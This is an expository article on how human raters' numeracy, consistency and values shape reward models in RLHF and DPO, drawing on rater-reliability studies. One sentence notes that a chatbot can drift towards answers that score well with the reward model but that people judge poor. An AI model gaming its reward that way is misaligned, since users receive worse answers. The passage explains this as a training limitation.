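# Rater numeracy and competence in preference-based AI alignment

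## How do human ratings train an AI model, and where does rater skill enter?

Developers train AI chatbots partly on human opinion. A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing, after which it writes fluently but does not reliably give useful or harmless answers. Developers then pay raters (many papers call them annotators, labelers or teachers) to read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Each choice is called a preference comparison. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way of using many such comparisons to change the model's behaviour. It became widely known with the release of ChatGPT, as Lambert (2025) recounts in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

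Standard RLHF weights every rater's choice equally, but some raters may read more closely or understand the material better than others. One trait that could matter is numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers, especially probabilities and proportions.

### From one choice to a trained model

In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot whether a drug that prevents strokes is worth taking. A rater sees two answers on a screen and picks one. In the first, the "50% answer", the chatbot writes that the drug cuts the risk of a stroke by 50% and that most people do well on it. In the second, the "full answer", it writes that over ten years the drug lowers the risk of a stroke from 2% to 1%, that it raises the risk of serious bleeding from 1% to 3%, and that the decision depends on how the user feels about those two outcomes.

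Raters can often indicate how strongly they prefer one answer to another. Lambert describes five-point scales with a tie in the middle and eight-point scales without one. But before training, developers commonly reduce each rating to which answer the rater preferred, so a rater who was nearly indifferent leaves the same record as one who was certain. The record also shows only that the rater judged one answer better than the other, and both answers may be wrong.

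No developer can ask raters about every answer a chatbot might ever write, so a second model fills the gap. This reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the score *r* of an answer to a given prompt. What ties the scores to the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It assigns each answer a positive strength, and the chance that a judge prefers one answer to another is its share of their combined strength. With each strength written as *e* raised to the answer's score, this becomes

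P(A chosen over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

When the two scores are equal, the chance is 50%. With a gap of 1 it is 73%, and with a gap of 3 it is 95%. Adding ten points to every score changes none of the predictions, because they depend only on the gap.

To fit the reward model, the developer adjusts its parameters so as to make the following sum, taken over all the comparisons in the data, as large as possible:

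Σ log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If most raters choose the full answer, its score rises above that of the 50% answer. Because the reward model is itself a language model, it also scores answers that no rater has seen.

The next step is reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm maximizes the average score minus a penalty, τ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the chatbot's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. The penalty is there because the reward model is only an estimate. In a statistical survey, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain that the chatbot can drift towards answers that score well but that people judge poor, such as repetitive or long-winded ones. This can happen even when the reward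 model is accurate on the original comparisons, because training moves the chatbot towards kinds of answer that were rare in them.

Here raters' mistakes can become patterns in the model's answers. If raters tended to prefer the 50% answer because 50% looks impressive, the reward model would learn to score that style of presentation highly. The chatbot could then use it on questions no rater had seen, such as ones about vaccines or surgery.

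Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model. If a chatbot is the best possible one for the objective just described, an answer's score equals τ × log(its probability under the trained chatbot ÷ its probability under the starting model), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from another's, so the developer can put the log-ratios straight into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the chatbot directly on the raters' choices. DPO is simpler to run, but it still uses the Bradley-Terry formula and so makes the same assumptions about raters.

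### Human ratings in 2026

Human preference data is now one of several training signals. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check whether an answer is right, and developers then train on the result without a rater. For open-ended tasks, a language model can act as the judge, either choosing between two answers as a rater would or scoring an answer against a rubric, a list of explicit criteria. Rubrics extend automatic scoring to questions without a single correct answer, but according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), this approach depends strongly on the quality of the judge.

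Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while one AI judgment costs less than a cent. Some developers buy no new human labels. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, used an existing open reward model and took only the prompts from an older set of human comparisons. The judgments that shaped that reward model, good or bad, therefore indirectly shape the new chatbot.

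The large laboratories still use human raters. Anthropic lists preference selection first among the tasks of the crowd workers who help improve its models, in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* includes human-preference data in the post-training material, as does a later summary of Gemini's training data (Google, 2026). According to Lambert, models that learned to reason through automatically checkable rewards still go through large amounts of RLHF. One reason is that checks for correctness cover only a narrow part of what people want. Liu and colleagues note that they leave out helpfulness, safety, tone and style.

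Nobody outside the laboratories knows the balance between human and AI judgments in training the newest models. Lambert points to research in which the best mixture sent the difficult comparisons to people and the rest to an AI judge. If developers work that way, human raters judge the comparisons where skill should matter most. Raters' skill also limits the level of quality their ratings can confirm. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), on training models to write like experts, says that the preferences of non-experts "cannot certify expert" quality.

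### What the pooled fit leaves out

The sum that the developer maximizes has a term for each comparison, with a chosen answer and a rejected one, and nothing in it depends on who chose. Sometimes the rater's identity is lost even earlier, when developers combine several raters' judgments of the same output, a step that *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) includes in its outline of the method. After a majority vote, for instance, only the verdict remains. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, describes the standard objective as one that drops the index for the rater. As Liu and colleagues put it, the formula assumes that all raters share one preference mechanism. Under that assumption, any two raters facing the same pair of answers have the same probability of choosing the first.

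The simplest repair is to give each rater a reliability parameter, beta, which multiplies the gap:

P(A chosen over B by this rater) = σ(β × (r(A) − r(B))).

The scores *r* are still common to everyone. Beta describes how closely one rater's choices follow them. A beta of zero means random choice, a beta of 1 gives back the ordinary formula, and a very large beta means that the rater almost never picks the lower-scoring answer. A negative beta would describe a rater who tends to pick the lower-scoring answer. (In papers on DPO the same letter usually stands for the penalty strength τ, which has nothing to do with raters.)

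| Beta | Picks the better answer, score gap of 1 | Picks the better answer, score gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 65% |
| 1 | 73% | 95% |
| 2 | 88% | 99.8% |

With a gap of 1, a rater with a beta of 2 picks the better answer 88% of the time, and a rater with a beta of 0.2 picks it 55% of the time, which is hard to tell from coin-flipping without a lot of data. If the developer knows both betas, one choice from the first rater provides about 42 times as much Fisher information, the usual statistical measure, about the size of the gap as one choice from the second, but the pooled fit counts the two choices equally.

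How much harm this does depends on which raters judge which topics. Suppose these two raters each judge half the comparisons on every topic. The better answer then wins 72% of the time when the true gap is 1 and 82% of the time when it is 3. A pooled fit, which takes beta to be 1 for everyone, would estimate those gaps as about 0.9 and 1.5. The order is still correct, but large differences in quality shrink. Suppose instead that the rater with a beta of 2 judges all the coding answers and the other rater judges all the medical ones. The same true gap of 1 would be estimated as 2 in coding and 0.2 in medicine. Reinforcement learning uses the size of the scores, so the extra reward for giving the better answer would be ten times as large in coding as in medicine, only because different raters judged the two topics.

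Only the product of beta and the gap can be estimated from raters' choices, so any method for estimating beta has to separate the two. A single beta per rater is also crude because, as Liu and colleagues point out, the same person may be highly reliable on some kinds of prompt and much less so on others. Statisticians have begun to let beta vary with the type of prompt or the rater's background.

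Beta is separate from a rater's habits on a rating scale, such as giving most answers between 60 and 80 out of 100 or using the whole range. Raj studied these habits in PRISM, a dataset of conversations and ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries, by fitting a personal baseline and stretch for each of 1,394 raters. This reduced the typical error in predicting their scores from 25.5 points to 23.3. The share of pairs in which the model correctly predicted the winner did not change, because stretching or shifting a scale leaves the answers in the same order.

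### Why two raters disagree

Suppose one rater picks the 50% answer and another picks the full answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists many things that shift such judgments, including instructions, culture, expertise, fatigue and interface design. It also separates labelling mistakes from cases where more than one answer is acceptable. For studying rater skill, it helps to divide the causes of disagreement a little further, into carelessness, lack of skill, different readings of the question, and different values.

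Carelessness is the easy case, because a low beta describes it well and its effects largely average out over many comparisons. For example, a tired rater who skims the first line of each answer before choosing might choose differently on another day.

Lack of skill is different from carelessness, because a rater can read every word attentively and still be unable to tell which answer is better. Sometimes such a rater guesses, and guesses look just like carelessness in the data. Sometimes the rater errs consistently in one direction.

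Two attentive and capable raters may also understand the task differently. If the instructions ask for the more helpful answer, one may take that to mean the answer that tells the user what to do, and the other the answer that best informs the user. Better instructions would resolve this difference.

The remaining disagreement is a value difference, which would persist even if both raters understood the answers fully and judged with care. One rater thinks a worried person deserves a plain recommendation, while the other thinks patients should weigh their own risks. Neither has made an error, and no training course would or should remove the disagreement.

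A model with one shared set of scores and a beta for each rater cannot represent that last case. Suppose four raters are equally careful, but three want plain recommendations and the fourth wants the figures. The shared scores will reflect what the three prefer. The fourth rater, who is perfectly consistent, will keep choosing the lower-scoring answer and so will receive a negative beta, as though she were confused, when in fact she has different scores of her own.

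Numeracy matters here because a lack of it can look like a matter of taste. A numerate rater might turn the drug's percentages into counts. Among 1,000 people over ten years, the drug prevents 10 strokes and causes 20 serious bleeds. The "50%" is half of a small number, and the 50% answer leaves out the bleeding. Another rater reads the same two answers with equal care but does not make that conversion. To her, 50% is a big improvement and 2% to 1% is hardly anything, so the full answer seems to dwell on minor details. If asked why she preferred the 50% answer, she might well say it was clearer and more encouraging, which sounds like a preference about style and for some raters would be one.

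The recorded choice is the same either way. Someone would have to explain the figures to her and ask again to find out which explanation is right. If she switches, her first choice reflected a difficulty with percentages rather than her considered preference, which is what she would prefer after understanding the options and reflecting on them. If she keeps the 50% answer because she wants a chatbot to be brief and reassuring, the disagreement is about values.

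Her error, if it is one, may also be very stable. She could pick the 50% answer every time a pair like this came up, which would give her high self-consistency (the same judgment on repeated items), while her ratings had little validity as a measure of which answer serves the user better. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is high in noise and low in bias. That fits carelessness fairly well, but it would not fit a misreading that many raters share, because more comparisons from the same kind of rater would only strengthen the reward model's preference for the wrong answer. If most raters in the pool misread the percentages this way, the common scores would favour the 50% answer, and the numerate minority would get the low betas on such prompts.

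## When does a rating reflect a considered preference?

The rater who picks the 50% answer every time would make the same choice tomorrow. "Considered preference" can mean at least four things, and whether her choice counts as one depends on which meaning is used.

A rater's preference can be considered in four senses. It can be stable, so that she would express it again on another day. It can be informed, so that it would survive learning the relevant facts, such as how small a risk is before a drug halves it. It can be coherent with her other choices, so that if she ranks answer A above B and B above C, she also ranks A above C. Finally, it can be endorsed on reflection, so that she stands by it once she sees what it implies.

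A preference can easily have some of these properties without the others. The rater who likes the 50% answer has a preference that is stable and may well be coherent, but it is not informed. Another rater might know every relevant fact and find the two answers so evenly matched that his choice changes from week to week.

### Choices people want to take back

Many philosophers judge what is good for a person by what she would want under ideal conditions, with full deliberation and no errors of reasoning. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) bring this idea into economics, tracing it to Peter Railton and Michael Smith, among others. They concede that no experiment reaches the ideal conditions, so they have to assume that going part of the way helps. That assumption might be wrong, because someone who exaggerates both the benefit and the danger of a drug could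 end up further from her ideal choice if an experimenter corrects only one error.

The statistician Leonard Savage supplied a famous example from his own experience. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, retell it. Savage considered two choices:

- $500,000 for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing
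- an 11% chance of $500,000, or a 10% chance of $2.5 million

Savage first took the certain money in one choice and the chance of a larger prize in the other, as many people do. That pair of choices violates expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. To see why, he imagined each choice as a draw from 100 tickets. In each choice, 89 of the tickets pay the same whichever option he takes. On the other 11, both choices are between $500,000 for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of $2.5 million. He decided that he preferred the $500,000, reversed his second choice and concluded that he had corrected an error.

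In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) ran an experiment with 110 people, mostly undergraduates, with real money at stake. Subjects first decided, for each rule, whether to let it choose for them or to choose for themselves. Under one of the six rules, someone who takes A over B and B over C automatically gets A over C. On average, about 85% of subjects accepted a given rule. Each rule also had a deliberately unappealing reverse, which in this example would give the person C over A. Only about 10% accepted the reverses.

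The subjects then chose between lotteries that had led people in earlier research to break the rules. Those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who had not. Finally, each subject saw every conflict between her choices and the rules she had accepted, side by side and in neutral wording. She could change her choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was. Nielsen and Rehbeck later ran a shorter version online with 500 people and a single rule, independence, which is close to the principle Savage used. Under this rule, a preference between two lotteries should stay the same when both are mixed with the same third lottery.

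| Conflicts with | Changed the lottery choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six rules, laboratory (468 conflicts) | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| The reversed rules, laboratory (124) | 20% | 35% | 33% |
| Independence, online (471) | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Reversed independence, online (216) | 31% | 22% | 41% |

In the laboratory, people mostly changed their choices when those conflicted with a sensible rule, and mostly dropped the rule when it was a silly one. That is good evidence that they were not just doing what the screen suggested, and that many of the original choices were mistakes by their own standards. Online, people changed their choices to fit the reversed independence rule as often as the real one. Independence is the hardest of the six rules to grasp, and in the laboratory too its results differed less from those for its reverse. Even so, the online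 subjects came from Prolific, where AI researchers also recruit raters, and their revisions are weak evidence of what they would endorse on reflection.

The conflicts that people left unresolved are just as hard to interpret. Ninety percent of subjects accepted the most popular rule, dominance, which favours a lottery that offers a better chance of beating any given amount. Of those, 85% broke it at least once, and after seeing the conflict they left 49% of the violations uncorrected. The three rules with the most uncorrected violations all involve mixtures of probabilities, and Nielsen and Rehbeck could not tell whether subjects rejected the rules' implications or did not understand the explanation. Tiredness also played some part. In a version of the experiment with more conflicts to review, subjects left 33% of the first ones unresolved and 65% of the last ones.

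This makes it harder to test the rater who likes the 50% answer by explaining the figures and asking her again. If she keeps her choice, she may have a considered preference for short, reassuring answers, or she may not have understood the explanation. If she switches, the result is also ambiguous. In the online study, subjects with below-average scores on a test of cognitive reflection (puzzles with a tempting wrong answer) were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit the independence rule as to drop it (36% against 17%). Those with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either. The lower scorers may have found the rule a useful guide to a hard decision, or they may have just deferred to it.

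Benjamin and colleagues asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments. The students faced the same gambles in seven formats, such as a two-stage decision tree or a plain list of final probabilities. Students who chose differently in two formats saw both choices on one screen and could say whether the difference made sense and revise either choice. Among the 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later, inconsistencies between formats fell from 22.4% of those possible to 8.4%, and circular rankings fell from 38.1% to 5.3%.

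As a check, the researchers also showed students pairs of choices that already agreed. Students revised 1.9% of those, against 46.0% of the conflicting pairs, so they were not changing answers at random. But only the conflicting pairs hinted that something was wrong, because they put two contradictory choices side by side. Students also kept choosing differently depending on whether the screen reminded them of things that could have happened but had not, and this inconsistency did not shrink at all. Since they gave up most other inconsistencies under the same pressure, this one looks more like a considered preference.

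Reconsidering their choices cut the estimated random error in the students' decisions by 70%, without systematically changing their average risk aversion. If raters of AI answers behaved the same way, reconsidering would make their ratings less noisy without changing the average. The average could change for the 50% answer, however, because the suspected error there is in one direction.

Practice without any prompting helps less. In *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), subjects who chose repeatedly broke most rules of consistency less often by the end. But in their last 15 decisions, a third of them still violated the rule that an option picked from a long menu should also be picked from a shorter one that includes it. The evidence on prompted revision is thin, and all of it concerns gambles. In *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (2023),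 which studied bets with unknown odds, some people also came to see their own choices as mistakes. According to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), only a handful of experiments since 2010 have tried to separate mistakes from intended choices, and both main methods involve some "education" or "preaching".

Asking raters to justify their choices is a much weaker test than the economists' method, which showed subjects their conflicting choices together and allowed changes. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people compare pairs of AI answers and then explain each choice. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the rejected answer labelled as the chosen one. Raters missed 91% of the 200 swaps. One rater picked an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to Venus, then praised the other answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, as "specific and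 accurate". The page showed only one answer at a time, so poor memory explains some of this. Some raters' reasons also still matched their original choice. But a fluent reason doesn't prove that a rater has reflected.

### There may be nothing to recover

Economists who treat inconsistent choices as errors often reconstruct what the person would have chosen without those errors. Infante and colleagues think this method, called preference purification, rests on a false picture of the mind. In that picture, each person has an inner, perfectly rational agent with complete and consistent preferences, and ordinary psychology is a faulty shell around it. No psychological theory gives any reason to expect such an agent.

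In an experiment with coffee mugs, students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already had the mug wanted $7.12 to give it up. The gap looks irrational because both groups could end up with the same things, but it does not follow that either price is the true one.

Their main argument concerns a man called Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They imagine a version of Joe with unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control, who knows exactly how good the fruit is for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If none of this settles which is better for him overall, he breaks no principle of reasoning by taking whichever is at the front, and the real Joe has no hidden preference to find. Savage's case is similar, because he could have become consistent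 by reversing his first choice instead of his second, and logic did not determine which to reverse.

Thoma (2026) notes in *The precision fallacy* that an economist can define purified preferences without an inner agent, as the preferences a person ought to have given her actual desires and commitments. Thoma grants that rationality requires everyone to have precise and consistent preferences, but argues that this requirement doesn't settle what those preferences should be. Someone choosing between a small flat with a short commute and a large one near nature with a long commute may never have decided how much commuting a bigger living room is worth. Rationality may require her to decide, but nothing in the theory or in her own desires determines how. Until she does, there is no fact about which flat she "really" prefers, and a researcher who asks her to reflect may be prompting her to create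 a preference.

For ratings of AI answers, the objection is weak where a rater gets a fact wrong and stronger where she has to weigh one value against another. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plain mistakes, as when a household pays more than it needs to for identical electricity because the tariffs are confusing. A rater can make the same kind of mistake when choosing between the two drug answers. The drug causes more serious bleeds than it prevents strokes, so a rater who believes otherwise is wrong whatever she values, and it makes sense to say that she would correct her judgment on reflection. But she also has to decide how far a worried patient's need for reassurance should count against a full account of the risks. That decision is more like the choice between cake and fruit, and she may have no considered preference about it yet.

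Infante and colleagues do not object to a more modest practice they call regularisation, in which a researcher fits a consistent model to inconsistent choices because the model is useful, without claiming to have found what people truly wanted. A reward model that fits one score per answer to conflicting ratings is easier to defend as regularisation than as a discovery of raters' real preferences.

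### Four kinds of rating

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) sorts ratings by how much they reveal about what the rater values. Its examples come from the PRISM dataset, in which some raters scored exactly the same answer to the same prompt more than once.

| Kind of rating | What lies behind it | Test that bears on it | Scores one rater gave the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference and answers because the task demands it | Repeat the item later | 10, 50 and 100 for a polite reply to "Hello" |
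| Constructed preference | The rater builds a judgment on the spot from whatever stands out | Reword the item without changing its meaning | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misread the answer, the task or the scale | Swap the order of the answers | 47 and 1 for an answer that only repeated the prompt |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real attitude, though perhaps not a settled one | Check that it passes the other tests and fits the rater's views on related items | 63 and 85 for agreeing with a political statement about insurrection |

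Each kind needs a different remedy. A developer can discard non-attitudes or give them less weight, and can fix the task or screen raters if artifacts are common. If preferences are constructed, the developer can ask better questions, though these preferences still contain some information. A rater who picks the same answer in 75% of contexts has expressed a weak preference, equivalent to a score gap of about 1.1 in the Bradley-Terry model. Only genuine preferences raise the question of how to combine people's differing values.

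The tests separate the kinds less neatly than the table suggests. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which a PRISM rater's two scores for an identical answer differed by at least 15 points. They counted 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 artifacts and 1 genuine but unsettled preference. All 44 cases had failed the same test, repeating the rating, so the researchers had to sort them by judging the content. They reasoned that nobody could plausibly have a preference about a reply to "Hello", and they classified all 18 cases of that generic sort as non-attitudes. But a slip with the rating slider would produce the same inconsistency. The researchers acknowledge that others might classify borderline cases differently. Because they looked only at inconsistent scores, their counts don't measure how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

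Rewording has its own difficulty, since someone has to decide whether two wordings mean the same thing. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful requests to an AI are, one person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The same person gave 0 to a request for a plan to maximize power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues treat the two requests as equivalent, but their average ratings across raters were 80 and 65, so many raters may have seen a real difference between them.

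This test works better with figures, because arithmetic guarantees that the two versions are equivalent. A researcher could show the rater a pair of answers with the drug's effects in percentages and, some weeks later, the same pair with counts per 1,000 people. If she picks the 50% answer the first time and the full answer the second, her choice depended on the format. Repeating the pair in its original format would not reveal this.

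### Three ways to score a rater

A developer assessing a rater can usually check how well the rater agrees with other raters, with an expert, and with their own earlier judgments. None of these checks directly measures considered preference.

Agreement with other raters is easy to measure because the data already exist. It is a useful check on competence when errors are scattered and the majority is right. When most raters share a misreading, those who make the same mistake score well. People with unusual values also score lower. Even competent people can show low agreement on open-ended answers, so a single rater's low score is weak evidence of incompetence. Wu's raters matched the existing labels in a widely used dataset 56.1% of the time, and the researchers who built that dataset had agreed with their own raters only about 63% of the time.

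An expert's answer can expose an error that the whole pool shares. It is most useful for comparisons like the one between electricity tariffs, where the ranking does not depend on taste. In other comparisons, the expert's answer also reflects the expert's values. A doctor who thinks patients should always weigh their own risks will mark the full answer as correct, and a rater who understood everything but prefers a plain recommendation will lose points for disagreeing.

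Checking a rater's self-consistency requires no majority verdict or expert. It can catch guessing, but it also penalizes honest uncertainty. A rater who picks the better of two close answers 73% of the time will give the same verdict twice only 61% of the time. A high score shows only that the rater applies some rule steadily. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative, while others take it to mean emotionally supportive or easy to act on. This rater can have real preferences and pass every repeat test, but the ratings are not a valid measure of helpfulness in the developer's sense. To detect this, a researcher has to ask raters what they think the word means, or look for groups of raters who respond differently to particular items but otherwise judge alike.

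An invented example shows how far these measures can diverge. Three raters each judge 100 pairs of medical answers twice, some weeks apart. In 60 pairs, one answer is plainly better, and both the expert and most of the rater pool prefer it. In the other 40, as in the drug example, most of the pool prefers the answer with the impressive percentage, while the expert prefers the fuller one.

Ana reads percentages the way most of the pool does, and picks the majority's answer 90% of the time. Ben understands the figures but is often distracted, so he picks the expert's answer 80% of the time. Carla takes "helpful" to mean informative and always picks the more detailed answer. That answer is better in half of the 60 plain pairs and is the expert's choice in all 40 others. If Ana's and Ben's lapses are random, the expected scores are as follows.

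| Rater | Agrees with the majority | Agrees with the expert | Agrees with herself or himself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 58% | 82% |
| Ben | 56% | 80% | 68% |
| Carla | 30% | 70% | 100% |

Each rater ranks first on one measure and last on another. A developer who kept only the most self-consistent rater would keep Carla, and would train a chatbot to write long answers. Ben is the least self-consistent, but his errors are the easiest to correct. If nine raters like him judged every pair independently, their majority verdict would match the expert's on 98% of pairs. The majority verdict of nine raters like Ana would match the expert's on only 60%, because they would all make the same mistake on the same 40 pairs.

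This assumes that Ana is mistaken. She might instead understand the figures and think that frightened patients need a short, encouraging answer. Every number in the table would stay the same, but her 58% would then reflect a difference in values between her and the expert.

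## How much do raters differ in reliability?

The invented raters Ana, Ben and Carla would repeat their verdicts 82%, 68% and 100% of the time. If real raters differed that much, and those differences lasted from week to week, a developer could gain a lot by estimating a beta for each rater. But a rater may also contradict herself because the two answers were close or because she was tired. Distinguishing these causes requires data in which the same people judge the same items more than once, and AI preference datasets rarely contain many repeats.

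### Similar prompts, different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated prompts in PRISM, where people scored chatbots' answers, and in PluriHarms, where 100 people scored how harmful requests to an AI were. Both datasets used 100-point scales. PluriHarms raters never saw the same request twice, so the researchers used a small language model to measure how similar two prompts were in meaning. They kept pairs with a similarity of at least 0.9 (out of 1) in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the same rater's two scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the shifts in a rater's scores.

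By this count, 19.9% of the PRISM pairs and 35.7% of the PluriHarms pairs were inconsistent. The median rate per rater was 56.4% in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms. The researchers concluded that inconsistency is routine for the typical rater and not caused by a few unreliable ones.

The typical PRISM rater seems to be inconsistent on more than half of her pairs, yet only a fifth of pairs overall are inconsistent, probably because the two figures describe different sets of pairs. In a robustness check on a far larger PRISM pool with the same similarity cutoff, 54.9% of pairs were inconsistent, and the median of 56.4% seems to belong to that pool. The rate was just as high when the two prompts were identical, and PRISM raters often score several models' answers to one prompt, so most of these pairs probably involve two different answers. A reliable rater can give 85 to a good answer and 40 to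 a poor one.

The smaller pool has a milder version of the same problem. Only 65 of its 136 inconsistent pairs involved the same answer, so the 19.9% does not measure how often people change their minds about an answer they have already scored.

The PluriHarms rate depends just as much on the choice of pairs. It comes from seven pairs of requests, and the researchers judged that in four of them the two requests deserved different scores. In one of those four, both requests are about how to win someone's trust online, but one is about children under 12 and the other is about teenagers. The last three rows of the table show the pairs the researchers considered equivalent.

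| Similar prompts scored by the same rater | Pairs of scores | About 15 points apart or more |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, smaller pool | 683 | 19.9% |
| PRISM, larger pool | 43,933 | 54.9% |
| PluriHarms, all seven pairs of requests | 673 | 35.7% |
| PluriHarms, education of Goldman Sachs executives | 100 | 11.0% |
| PluriHarms, reverse-engineering an app | 90 | 36.7% |
| PluriHarms, overriding a reactor's controls | 91 | 41.8% |

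The 11% and 42% rates come from almost the same people, so the difference is due to the items. Nearly everyone found the Goldman Sachs questions harmless and scored both close to zero, which leaves little room for inconsistency. The rate also depends on the threshold. In an even wider PRISM pool, it fell from 54% to 21% when the researchers required a gap of twice the rater's own standard deviation.

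### The same comparison three days later

A cleaner test is to show a rater exactly the same pair of answers again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this kind from October 2026. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal details about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%).

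If each person has a usual choice and departs from it at random, a repeat rate of 68% means that people make their usual choice 80% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, beta times the score gap would then be about 1.4. The true figure may be a little higher, because a second verdict of "about the same" counted as a change.

Participants chose the same answer again 74% of the time (34 of 46) when they had first called it "much better", and 59% of the time (17 of 29) when they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons this difference could be chance, but the Bradley-Terry model predicts it, and it led the researchers to test their reward model only on the strong preferences.

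The overall rate is uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction, and probably more, because all 75 comparisons come from ten people. Ten people are also far too few to show how much raters differ.

### Do some people waver more than others?

Ghafouri and colleagues tried to measure this with an inconsistency ratio, which they calculated for each PluriHarms rater in four steps:

1. Three language models sorted the requests into 36 harm themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed.
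2. For each theme in which a rater had scored at least five requests, they calculated the variance of her scores.
3. They repeatedly drew the same number of requests at random from everything she had scored, and averaged the variances of those random sets.
4. They divided the variance within the theme by the average variance of the random sets.

Suppose a rater gives five self-harm requests scores of 70, 75, 80, 85 and 90, which have a variance of 62.5. If random sets of five of her scores have an average variance of 625, her ratio for self-harm is 0.1. A ratio near 1 would mean her scores vary about as much within the theme as across all themes, which Ghafouri and colleagues read as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

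No request appears twice in this calculation, so the ratio is at best an indirect measure of self-consistency. A careful rater might notice that some self-harm requests are meant to prevent injury and others to cause it, and score them very differently, which would raise her ratio.

Most raters' average ratios were below 1, and the averages formed a single peak with no separate cluster of bad raters. This is evidence against a few careless people causing most of the inconsistency. Raters could still differ considerably, just as people's heights vary even though they also form a single peak.

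Ghafouri and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 2,216 ratios from 97 raters to see where the variation came from. Differences between raters accounted for about 11% of the total variance (0.008), differences between harm themes for 51% (0.036), and the residual for 37% (0.026). They conclude that inconsistency is not a stable individual trait that anyone could predict in advance, partly because characteristics such as age and education barely predicted it.

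The 11% probably understates how much raters differ in general noisiness, because the ratio divides by each rater's own baseline. A rater who adds random error to every score raises the variance within themes and the variance of the random sets by the same amount, so most of the effect cancels. Suppose a rater's scores would have a variance of 500 within a theme and 600 in a random set if she made no random errors, for a ratio of 0.83. Random errors of about 20 points per score would add 400 to both variances and raise the ratio to 0.90. Errors of 40 points would make her scores far less useful but raise the ratio only to 0.95.

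The same figures also allow a less pessimistic reading, in which the differences between raters are small (a standard deviation of about 0.09) but look dependable. Each rater contributed about 23 ratios, and averaging them would shrink the residual variance from 0.026 to about 0.001 if the residuals are independent. Close to 90% of the variation in raters' averages would then come from real differences between raters that hold across themes.

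Two studies of moral choices suggest larger differences between people. Their task has the same form as a preference comparison, though it does not involve AI answers. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as expected years of life gained and time on the waiting list. In the larger of two experiments, participants attended up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered so that people would not recognize the pairs.

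The researchers measured each person's stability on a pair of patients as how often she picked the patient she chose more often overall. Stability averaged about 99% on the three pairs where almost everyone favoured the same patient. On the three contested pairs it averaged 86% to 88%, and individuals ranged from 50% to 100%. The standard deviation across people was about 14 points on each contested pair. Chance alone would produce 8 to 11 points if everyone were equally stable, so some people were less stable than others.

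Haste does not seem to explain the inconsistency. On contested pairs, people took longer over choices that went against their usual pick than over choices that matched it. They were also less consistent when a Bradley-Terry model fitted to each person's choices gave the two patients similar priority.

After accounting for that closeness, Boerstler and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.011 between people and 0.007 left over, so differences between people account for about 61% of the combined variance. This figure applies to the closest choices, and people differ less when choices are clearer. People whom the model treated as exactly torn still made their usual choice 86% of the time, whereas coin flips would give about 59% over 20 repeats, so they must have had steady reasons that the model missed. Part of the 61% may therefore reflect how well the model fits each person rather than how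 reliable that person is.

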